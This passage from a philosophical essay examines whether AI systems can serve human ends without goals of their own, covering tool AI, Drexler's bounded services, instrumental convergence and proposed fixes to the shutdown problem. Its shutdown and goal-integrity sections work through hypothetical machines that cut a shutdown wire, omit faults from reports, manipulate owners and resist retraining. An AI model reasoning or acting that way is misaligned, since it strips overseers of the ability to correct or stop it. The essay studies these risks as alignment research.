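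In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an adviser without even the goal of answering well. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, he called this adviser a tool and used Google Maps as his model. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

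Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then displays the result in a form people can understand, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all existing software. The user of a tool supplies the ends, first by choosing the quantity to maximise and then by judging the suggestions by everything else that matters to them.

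The post *Tools versus agents* shows why the user's judgement matters. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might suggest killing everyone, or curing all diseases and making everybody young and immortal. No sane reader would choose the first plan, but Armstrong has pointed out that the summary of a plan might leave out its main drawback, or present it in the most attractive light. This could happen without any intent to deceive if the program had no good measure of which consequences people would want to know about. The problem would also be much harder to spot in a plan with thousands of steps.

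Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* treats Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of oracle, one that makes plans and doesn't modify itself. Whether such a system leaves the ends to people depends on how it chooses its answers. A pure predictor gives the answer that its evidence makes most probable, whatever anyone will do with it. Another system might choose the answer *x* with the highest value of

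Σₛ P(s | it answers x) U(s)

This system chooses its words for their effect on the world. It is an agent with a goal, U, even though it has no robot arms and can act only by producing sentences.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to build an AI that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world from observations rather than to act in it or please people. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions using those theories. Both represent uncertainty, so the system gives probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

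Bengio and his colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI to check the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a threshold. People would express their ends by defining harm and choosing the threshold. The whole arrangement would be more than an adviser, since the supervised agent would have a goal of its own.

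### Services with bounded tasks

Many tasks require an AI to act, and Drexler proposes dividing the work. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do particular kinds of work, including developing more AI. Some of these services can be agents, but the collection doesn't need a single agent that learns, plans and acts for the whole.

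In the factory, one service might forecast demand while several others propose production schedules and another checks them for faults. The owner picks a schedule. A control system then runs line 1 for a day with a fixed amount of steel, and a monitor reports what happened. Each service receives a task with limits on its authority and resources, and returns finished work. The owner's ends shape the choice of schedule and the limits on each task.

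Drexler later called this kind of arrangement an "open agency", in contrast to a single opaque agent. He compares it to large organisations, where planning teams produce options, managers choose among them, and operational units carry out assignments within a budget. Such organisations can send spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understands everything and no single agent controls the whole project. A system that generates a plan need not be committed to it, since people can reject the plan. Drexler adds that a bounded task, unlike an open-ended goal, gives a system little reason to seek power or resources.

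Drexler also separates learning from performing. A child is intelligent because of what it can learn and an adult because of what they can do, but in people the two abilities are mixed together. Developers can train a model and then freeze it, so that it doesn't change itself while in use. He expects the services to check each other, because some will compete to produce the best plan and others will criticise the plans. The system's safety would depend on this structure, and no component would have to be completely trustworthy.

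Nate Soares, who leads the organisation that grew out of the Singularity Institute, told Drexler that this division would fail. Either the separate services would lack what is essential to intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. Drexler's comparison with human organisations doesn't fully answer this objection. A company can give its staff narrow jobs partly because they understand what the company is for and can fill the gaps in their instructions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people can divide authority among highly intelligent workers, but not that they can divide intelligence into parts that each lack a general understanding of the world.

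Drexler can reply that he doesn't need to divide intelligence in that way, because he wants to limit each system's authority and resources rather than its ability. The disagreement is then about whether those limits would hold for a system much more capable than the people who set them.

### An agent with one goal, to serve

An AI could also act freely in the world with serving people as its only final goal. Stuart Russell proposes this in *Human Compatible* (2019). He objects to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people cannot write down everything they care about and a capable machine will pursue whatever they wrote. His machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what these are and learns about them from what people do.

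This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask the owner what to make. Suppose the AI in the factory thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants pumps today and a 40% chance that the owner wants paperclips. A successful run of the product the owner wants scores 1, and anything else scores 0. As before, the pump line succeeds with probability 0.9 and the paperclip line with probability 0.8. Interrupting the owner lowers the score by 0.05.

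| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Run line 1 without asking | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Run line 2 without asking | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Ask, then run the line the owner wants | 0.54 + 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.81 |

The machine scores highest by asking, even without a separate rule to consult the owner. But if it were 99% sure that the owner wanted pumps, it would score 0.891 by running line 1 at once and only about 0.849 by asking. A machine that became confident too soon would therefore stop asking and serve the owner badly without detecting the problem.

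In Russell's design, an order is evidence about what a person prefers, and other evidence can outweigh it. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, wants the person's control to come first. In his 2024 essay series *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, he argues that an AI's only final goal should be corrigibility, which he describes roughly as helping its principal find and fix the AI's flaws. He would not give the AI a separate goal such as human welfare, since the principal can ask for whatever they think welfare requires.

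Suppose the owner orders paperclips when every sign suggests that pumps would please them more. Russell's machine, if it were sure enough, would have a reason to run line 1 anyway. Harms's machine would tell the owner about the signs and, if the owner still wanted paperclips, run line 2. People supply the ends in both designs, but Russell's machine works out what those ends are, whereas Harms's machine leaves the principal to state and change them. Harms's design also depends more on who the principal is, since a corrigible AI with a cruel principal would do cruel things, much as Simon's gun for hire would.

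### Serving desires that belong to someone else

In Hume's account, reason serves the passions of the person reasoning. Someone who longs for a fruit and learns where it grows will want to walk to the orchard, because the longing spreads to whatever will satisfy it. The factory owner's wish for pumps does not spread to the machine in this way, because the machine has only a belief that the owner wants them.

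According to the Humean theory of motivation, this belief will not by itself move the machine to do anything. A planner that counts paperclips could know exactly what the owner wants and still run line 2, using the knowledge only to predict when the owner might interfere. An AI that acts for someone else therefore needs its own standing desire to do what that person wants. Once it has this desire and learns that the owner wants pumps, it acquires the instrumental goal of making pumps.

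Human servants have such desires too. An employee may work for wages, out of loyalty or because the job is interesting, and Armstrong's captive obeys for fear of being shot. Both also have many other desires, which may conflict with the work. Designers of a means-only AI hope to build in the link between someone's wishes and the machine's actions directly, without those other desires.

The goal that engineers install also has to refer to the owner's wishes in the right way. If the owner wants pumps and the engineers copy that goal into the machine, it will go on wanting pumps after the owner has switched to bicycles. The machine's goal has to be that the owner gets whatever the owner wants, so that its instrumental goals change when the owner's wishes do.

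The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* raises doubts about whether a tool that someone orders to reach a goal differs from an agent that someone programs with the same goal. A person who pursues their own interests clearly differs from one who pursues somebody else's. But a human servant had desires before taking the job, while a machine had none before its makers gave it one, so it is not obvious whose goal the machine is pursuing.

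The difference appears when the order changes. Suppose the owner asks for pumps on Monday and paperclips on Tuesday. A machine that wants pumps for their own sake has no reason to welcome the new order, while one that wants to carry out the owner's current order will start making paperclips. The obedient machine therefore has an end that stays the same when the orders change, which is to do what its owner asks.

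Someone might object that this isn't a desire at all, since a calculator adds whatever numbers people enter without wanting to add. Karnofsky similarly called it a category error to describe his tool as "wanting" something. The objection seems right for a calculator and probably for a route planner, which follow a fixed procedure and then stop. It is less convincing for a machine that has to carry out an order over several months, cope with problems nobody foresaw and decide what the order implies in each case. Such a machine needs some way to rank outcomes, and it has to keep steering towards the ones it ranks higher.

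Soares defends a version of this view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways around obstacles to it. In the discussion of the post, a critic objected that he could plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that people can often do something without wanting that particular thing, but this is different from doing it without wanting anything at all. The critic, for instance, wanted to answer a question. If Soares is right, an AI that can carry out long tasks will want something, which could be to serve its principal. But he also holds that training a system to reach a target doesn't guarantee that it will want that target in particular.

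An AI that acts to serve people's ends is better described as having one well-chosen end than as having none. A purely predictive adviser comes closer to having none, because it doesn't need to rank states of the world. The difference matters because even the goal of serving people can set an AI against them. A machine with the goal of carrying out as many orders as possible would have a reason to encourage trivial orders, much as Bostrom's oracle might encourage easy questions. A machine with the goal of satisfying its owner's preferences might do so more easily by changing them. If it persuaded the owner to be content with paperclips on a day when the pump line was broken, it would succeed by its own measure. Designers could try to prevent this by counting only the preferences the owner had beforehand, but then the machine might resist if the owner later changed their mind independently.

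David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests another sense in which people could keep the ends. Bau (2026) asks whether an advanced AI could even do people's wanting for them, and answers that it could not. A plant wants sunlight much as a thermostat wants a certain temperature, but nobody consults a houseplant about urban planning. He says this is because the plant has no "normative authority", meaning that its goals do not settle what matters, and not because it is bad at identifying goals. An AI could similarly have an end of its own while people kept the authority to decide what is worth doing.

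Bau's distinction explains why having a goal doesn't by itself entitle a machine to a say, but it doesn't provide a way to enforce the arrangement. Unlike a houseplant, a highly capable machine might be able to overrule the planners, whether or not it had the authority.

If the Humean theory of motivation is false, a machine might not need a standing desire to serve, because a belief about what its owner wants could motivate it directly. That would not make its obedience more secure, since a belief that the owner's project was worthless could also motivate it to disobey.

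### Whether advisers would stay advisers

An AI that only advises avoids many of these problems, but people may want more than advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will displace tools for two reasons, one economic and the other related to intelligence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take up most of the time. Suppose each decision takes ten hours, five for the AI's analysis and five for a person's review. An AI that works a thousand times faster will finish its part in 18 seconds, but the decision will still take just over five hours, so the overall speed has not quite doubled. Removing the reviewer would then cut the time from about five hours to 18 seconds. As the AI improves, its owner therefore has more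 to gain by letting it act alone.

Gwern adds that the reviewer may become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, he says, games were increasingly won because the human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Someone who still approved every move would have very little control over the game.

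He also thinks advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver using Google Maps, for example, wants to arrive and would prefer not to drive at all. Law and fear of disaster may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to persist.

Gwern's more ambitious argument, about intelligence, is that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool because it has every option a tool has, plus others. If acting would not help, it can just give its answer. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument is also about the best possible agent, so it doesn't show that developers will get one that chooses well.

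He supports the claim with cases in which a system learns better by choosing what to look at. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a part fails, and it can test one part at a time. If it tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within about a degree. If it always tests halfway between the highest temperature known to be safe and the lowest known to cause failure, it will need about ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, and became superhuman at Go only by playing against itself and exploring positions those games did not contain.

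These examples are good evidence that a capable AI will have to make choices while it learns, but weaker evidence that it will have a final goal concerning the outside world. An AI that chooses which temperature to test next is still only learning about the part, and its owner can decide what to do with the result. The examples therefore count against an adviser that passively absorbs the data people provide, but not against one that runs its own experiments within agreed limits. Gwern has a better objection to that kind of adviser in GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, which turned out to be good at playing the role of an agent. Drexler accepts much the same point, saying that language models learn goal-directed patterns from human writing.

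Drexler nevertheless expects agents to matter less than Gwern does. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their value as instruments even as they became easier to build, because highly capable services could already do the same work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds that AI development has since moved towards systems made of many components, and that even products sold as "agentic" organise work on particular tasks rather than pursuing goals of their own.

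That trend supports Drexler's claim that useful systems don't need to be single agents with lasting goals. It also supports Gwern, since these products do things that an adviser would leave to a person. They then disagree mainly about the points at which Drexler wants people to choose between plans, and Amdahl's law suggests that whether these choices are worth the delay will vary with the task. In high-frequency trading, where profits depend on tiny fractions of a second, waiting for a human decision would eliminate almost all the profit. In a construction project that takes a hundred days, spending a day choosing the plan adds about 1% to the time, and a good choice is probably worth much more than that.

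But Drexler also expects AI to speed up the building. If the hundred days of work shrank to one, the day spent choosing would take up half the project, and a competitor that let its AI choose would finish in half the time.

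## Why an instrumental reasoner may resist correction

Whether an AI only advises people or acts for them, its principal (the person or body it is meant to serve) will sometimes need to stop it or change its goal. The factory's owner may notice a fault, or decide to make bicycles instead of pumps. If the machine then works to keep itself running, or to keep its old goal, the owner no longer supplies the ends. Several writers have argued that a machine that is good at finding means will have reasons to do this whatever its final goal, even if nobody programmed it to care about itself.

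### From a goal to a reason to survive

The planner that counts pumps expects to make 90 tomorrow if it is running and none if it isn't. Keeping itself running is therefore worth up to 90 pumps to it, for the same reason that repairing line 1 was. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

Bostrom generalises this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that counts grains of sand and one that calculates the digits of pi have different final goals, but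 both could benefit from more computers, and both would achieve less if someone turned them off. Bostrom avoids calling these goals drives because the word suggests an urge, and most people have good reason to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

The instrumental reason that matters most for correction is the reason to keep one's final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Suppose the owner plans to reprogram the machine tonight so that it counts bicycles. The machine judges this plan by its current goal. If it lets the owner go ahead, it expects no pumps tomorrow, and if it keeps its goal, it expects 90. It may know that it would pursue bicycles just as keenly afterwards, but bicycles have no value under its current goal. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people for much the same reason, even if he knew he would have no regrets after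 taking it.

Only final goals get this protection. An intelligent agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom thinks that software has an even more basic reason to keep its final goals than to survive, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as one keeps making pumps.

An agent like this might behave well for a long time, because it will cooperate with people if that is the best way to get pumps. Bostrom worries about what happens when its situation changes. He describes an agent that calculates pi and turns on humanity as soon as it expects to get more digits that way. People could have learned very little from its earlier good behaviour, because the agent had only an instrumental reason to behave well.

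Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that changes its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. For example, once a machine has switched its goal from making pumps to making bicycles, it has no goal of making pumps to neglect. This seems right if instrumental rationality only means not neglecting the means to one's current ends, but it is less reassuring about what a machine would do. A planner that maximises expected utility decides whether to let its owner in to change its goal while it still counts only pumps, so it gives that option a score of 0. It resists because of how it chooses, whether or not giving in would have been irrational.

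### When an agent would change its goals

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals. Other agents may refuse to make deals with one they can't trust, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check that it has. It may want to please others who care what its goals are. It may already have the final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and almost never affects a decision, it may delete that part.

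People change their values too, sometimes knowingly. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves the same change in values.

Designers could try to use these exceptions. A machine built to give its owner whatever the owner currently wants will switch to bicycles on request. But serving the owner is still a final goal, so the argument about goal-content integrity applies to it. If a court orders the owner to hand over control of the machine against the owner's wishes, the machine has a reason to resist. If the engineers gave it a slightly wrong idea of the owner's wishes, it has a reason to resist their correction, since by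 its present standard the correction would make it serve the owner worse.

### The shutdown problem

Shutdown is the simplest correction, because the machine only has to stop. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky ask whether any utility function would make a machine accept shutdown. They call an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist one.

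In their model the machine acts, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. Two utility functions score the result. U_N covers normal operation, and in the factory it counts pumps. U_S covers shutdown and rewards stopping safely. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

Under the combined function, the machine stops after a press because only stopping then adds to its score. But before a press, it can still influence whether anybody presses the button. Suppose a safe stop scores 1 and there is a 10% chance that the owner will press the button. If the machine leaves the button working, its expected score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 1 = 81.1. Cutting the wire to the button would take time worth two pumps but guarantee a score of 88, so the machine cuts the wire. Giving a safe stop a higher score would change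 the problem without solving it.

| Score for a safe stop | Score for a day's running | What the machine has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Prevent a press, by cutting the wire or reassuring the owner |
| 200 | 90 | Cause a press, for example by doing something alarming |
| 90 | 90 | Neither, until its predictions change |

The balance in the last row is fragile. If an oil change raises the expected output to 95 pumps, the machine again has a reason to prevent the press. Forbidding it to cut the wire wouldn't help much, because it would still gain from any way of avoiding the press that the rule didn't mention, such as leaving a fault out of its daily report.

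### Making the machine indifferent

Armstrong's proposal, known as utility indifference, is to recalculate the balance for every action the machine might take. Let V(a) be the normal score it expects after action *a* if nobody presses the button, and S(a) the shutdown score it expects after *a* if somebody does. When somebody presses, the machine receives its shutdown score plus a compensation of V(a) − S(a). If *p* is the probability of a press, its expected score for the action is

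(1 − p) V(a) + p [S(a) + V(a) − S(a)] = V(a)

The probability of a press no longer affects the machine's score, so the machine gains nothing by changing it. Cutting the wire now scores 88 and leaving it alone scores 90, because cutting it wastes two pumps' worth of time. Alarming the owner also wastes time.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, lists three things that a switch between two utility functions should achieve. The AI should have no incentive to prevent a press, no incentive to cause one, and an incentive to preserve the switch and its effect even if it can modify itself. The compensation achieves the first two aims but not the last. Since V(a) covers only the case in which nobody presses, the machine plans as though nobody will. If the wire frays and mending it would reduce the day's pumps from 90 to 89, the machine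 will leave it frayed. If it builds helper machines, and one that ignores the button takes slightly fewer resources to build than one that obeys it, it will build the one that ignores it. The helpers might then carry on after a press and make the stop much less safe, but this would not lower the machine's total score, because the compensation rises by exactly as much as the shutdown score falls.

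V(a), the expected score if nobody presses the button, also needs careful definition. Suppose steel arrives at noon, and a good delivery allows 160 pumps and a bad one 20, with equal chances. The average is 90. But the machine could arrange to send the owner a frightening message whenever the delivery is bad, so that the owner presses the button only on those days. If V(a) is calculated as the average over days when nobody presses, the machine would then score 160 for manipulating its owner. Researchers can avoid this by defining V(a) as the average output if the button were fixed as unpressed, whatever the delivery. This definition does not give the machine a reason to keep the button working.

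Soares and his colleagues also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to later versions of the machine and to any new systems it built. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, *New paper* (2014), they admit that none of the proposals met all their requirements, and call this simple problem "wide-open".

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, accept one of the incentives that the others tried to remove. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which would do useful work because people would shut it down in return. It would have no reason to stop anyone pressing the shutdown button, and if it became dangerous, one of the first things it would try to do is get itself shut down. The obvious danger, in the table's middle row, is that it would threaten or trick people into pressing the button, though Goldstein and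 Robinson argue that designers can overcome this. The proposal is most convincing as a safeguard for when something has already gone wrong, because the machine works only as a means to shutdown and would lose its reason to work if it found a quicker way to the button.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as a task for decision theorists, who need to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to give something up to do so. According to one of the theorems, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more willing it is to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, the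 more it will sacrifice to influence the button. This is a problem because long projects need patient agents.

A small example shows why the conditions are hard to escape. Suppose the machine is indifferent between stopping now and making 90 pumps by evening, and also between stopping now and making 95. If it ranks all outcomes consistently, it must be indifferent between 90 pumps and 95, so it doesn't care about pumps. A machine that does care about pumps can be indifferent between stopping and at most one of these outcomes. Utility indifference avoids this by changing the value of stopping to match the value of whatever the machine expected to make, which leads to the odd planning.

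Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that the machine ranks every pair of outcomes. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician would usually still be undecided if the law firm offered another ten pounds a year, whereas someone indifferent would then choose law. Thornley proposes to train machines to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a machine would prefer making 95 pumps by evening to making 90 by evening, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and running until evening, however many pumps it made by then. He argues that it would therefore not give up anything to change the chances of an early stop.

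An agent with gaps in its preferences might make foolish exchanges. It could swap a long day with 95 pumps for a short day, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the short day for a long one with 90 pumps, ending up with less than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It is harder to tell whether a highly capable system would keep such unusual preferences as it learned. He and his colleagues have trained small agents in simulated grids, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length while still doing well at each one. This shows that training can produce the pattern, though agents in a small grid have few ways to deceive anyone.

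### A machine that has a reason to defer

Russell's machine is uncertain what its owner wants, which leads it to ask and can also give it a reason to accept shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2017) model this in *The Off-Switch Game*. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does best by deferring, because the person's decision gives it information it would not have if it disabled the switch. Deferring to such a person always scores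 at least as well as the alternatives, since it keeps every gain and avoids every loss.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. The machine should still defer unless the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time. This threshold changes if the machine is more confident that its action is good.

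| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | e is below 3/7, about 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | e is below 2/11, about 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | e is below about 2% |

A machine that is 99% sure will therefore overrule a person who is wrong one time in twenty. This would be sensible if its confidence were justified, but people want an off switch largely for cases where a machine is confident and wrong, perhaps because its designers gave it a mistaken idea of what to look for in people's behaviour. Yudkowsky has raised the related objection that a machine which has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, even if what it learned was wrong.

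Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that the machine might not defer even when it is uncertain. One reason is that it might not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and expects to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example, might sometimes turn down free information. Bostrom had similarly noted that the formal models assume that knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself and that other agents can't see into the agent's mind.

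Neth's other reason is that a value-learning machine may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The owner may press the button because of a misread gauge or a rumour, in which case the press is weak evidence of whether the owner would want the pumps. The off-switch game is still a good answer to the claim that every goal-directed machine must resist shutdown, because it shows that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept it. But that reason depends on what the machine believes about itself and about the person.

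### Goals that need very little

Most of these arguments assume a machine that benefits from staying on. Drexler's bounded tasks don't require such a machine, and in *Reframing Superintelligence* he uses the orthogonality thesis itself to defend them. If almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence, a highly intelligent machine could have a goal that ends with the day's work, and it would then gain nothing from existing next week.

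Bostrom had considered limited goals in a footnote, where he imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, so it checks repeatedly, acquiring more resources for each test. Each check adds less to its probability of success than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no other action scores higher. As Bostrom says, this depends on checking not lowering the agent's score. If one count makes the agent 99.9% sure and a second would make it 99.99% sure, the second adds only 0.0009 to its probability of success, and a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale is enough to stop it. Designers could build in such a penalty, but it would have to cover every harmful kind of extra effort, which is harder than penalizing a second count.

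A limited goal also leaves a reason to resist shutdown before the task is complete. If a machine has to make 90 pumps by evening and has made 45 by noon, stopping it then would make it miss its target. An essay on the website Human Progress therefore proposes goals that apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to further instructions. Its example is a chess program, which never resists a reboot, even when it is about to win. But a chess program searches only through chess moves, which don't include ways to prevent a reboot. A machine that runs a factory for months has to plan for power cuts and other interruptions, so it needs some idea of what would stop it.

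The essay suggests adding a rule that cuts the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. Suppose the machine at noon would keep its score of 45 if it stopped, and could reach 90 if it resisted without the owner noticing. The rule will deter it if it thinks the owner has more than a 50% chance of catching it. Early in the morning, when it has made only 9 pumps and has little to lose, that chance would have to be above 90%. Such a rule is useful against clumsy resistance but much less useful against a machine that is good at hiding what it does.

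Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis relies on an unexamined idea of what it is to promote a goal. On the natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. That baseline can't be the agent doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the department alone. Doing nothing promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

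Sharadin accepts that acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but says this is alarming only if agents often face that choice. He compares it to Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but is no threat to anyone unless those are his only options. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts promoted most goals, but Sharadin argues that it doesn't. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to how the goal represents it. On that view, acquiring a huge stock of energy doesn't promote the goal of counting sand, because having the energy doesn't itself get any more sand counted.

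He concedes that extra resources seem more useful for open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, but replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds that even if having vast resources would be useful, pursuing them is difficult and can go badly wrong.

This is a strong argument against expecting intelligent agents in general to seize everything they can. It has less force in the shutdown problem, because once the owner reaches for the button, the machine has to choose between preventing the press and allowing it, and preventing it makes 90 pumps more likely. Adding a moderate option, such as asking the owner to wait ten minutes, helps only if the machine would score better by asking than by resisting.

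### Testing convergence with random desires

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help an agent, the agent will probably pursue them. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), treat these as separate claims. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to get it, because of the time it would take and the probability that he would fail. People sometimes answer that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs small has already assumed something about its desires.

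He then works out what an agent would pursue if nobody had shaped its desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives every possible course of history a random number for how much she wants it, drawn independently from distributions with the same average. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. She is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions whose expected consequences differ, so she is no more likely to prefer gathering resources to leaving them alone than the reverse.

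With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the random values she gives to its possible results, so it usually falls near the middle. An action with a certain result gets the full value of that result, which may be the highest of all. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, with the highest going to the action that leaves least to chance. This tendency doesn't favour most of the things on Bostrom's list, since the results of new technology or greater intelligence are often hard to predict.

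Sia also leans towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose that one prize appears each day for ten days, and she may take only one. If their values come from the same random distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/10, so she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten. This tendency can conflict with protecting her life. If she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives, the tendency favours Russian roulette.

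One reply to Gallow is that most real goals are not scattered at random over complete histories. A machine that values pumps will value two histories about equally if they contain the same pumps and differ only in the weather, and a better tool helps it in both. Even on Gallow's assumptions, his result about pairs of actions is compatible with a strong tendency over whole plans. If nine of ten equally attractive plans begin by acquiring a tool, the best plan has a 90% chance of beginning that way, even though any one plan is as likely as not to beat any other. The bias Gallow finds towards more choices allows for this, but it can conflict with the bias he finds against leaving things to chance, and it isn't obvious which would be stronger in a realistic decision. He also grants only for the sake of argument that designers should expect random desires, and thinks it takes empirical work to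 find out what real systems will want.

Keeping one's desires does best in Gallow's calculations of all the things on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between outcomes A and B tomorrow, or adopt new desires today that will certainly make her choose A. Changing her desires leads to one possible history, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If the values she places on all three histories come from the same distribution, the history with the change is the best only one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow accepts that this may make her unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants, though he denies that it makes her likely to exterminate anyone. Resisting shutdown is a much smaller threat than Bostrom's catastrophe, but an owner who wanted to switch the factory to bicycles would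 still have to deal with it.

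## Whether one can accept one conclusion and reject the other

The orthogonality thesis and the hope for an AI that only supplies means both depend on separability, but people who accept separability disagree about the hope. Pinker, LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, and conclude that people have little reason to fear intelligent machines. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same premise, yet they expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence by present methods, it will kill everyone. Either somebody has made a mistake in logic or the two sides are adding different assumptions to that premise. The logic is easiest to check by asking which machines could exist, before asking which ones people are likely to build.

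### One machine for every goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, for every final goal there is a possible, highly intelligent agent that has it. The hope is that there could be a single system that serves whatever goal its principal sets. Normally, a claim like the first doesn't imply a claim like the second. Every lock can have a key even if no key opens every lock. Likewise, there could be a brilliant machine that wants to make pumps and another that wants to make paperclips, but none that changes what it makes when its principal asks for something else.

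The inference works here because a goal can refer to the principal, and "Do what the principal directs" appears to be a goal like any other. If more or less any goal can go with high intelligence, this one can, so a highly intelligent machine could exist that makes pumps on Monday and paperclips on Tuesday because its principal asked for them. Armstrong comes close to this conclusion when he lists doing whatever the person with the gun orders among the instrumental goals that he thinks designers could turn into final ones.

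Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis but denies that an obedient superintelligence is possible needs a special reason to treat obedience as an exception. Armstrong allows exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals that are too complex. Neither applies to obedience, because it doesn't refer to the machine's intelligence and most orders are short.

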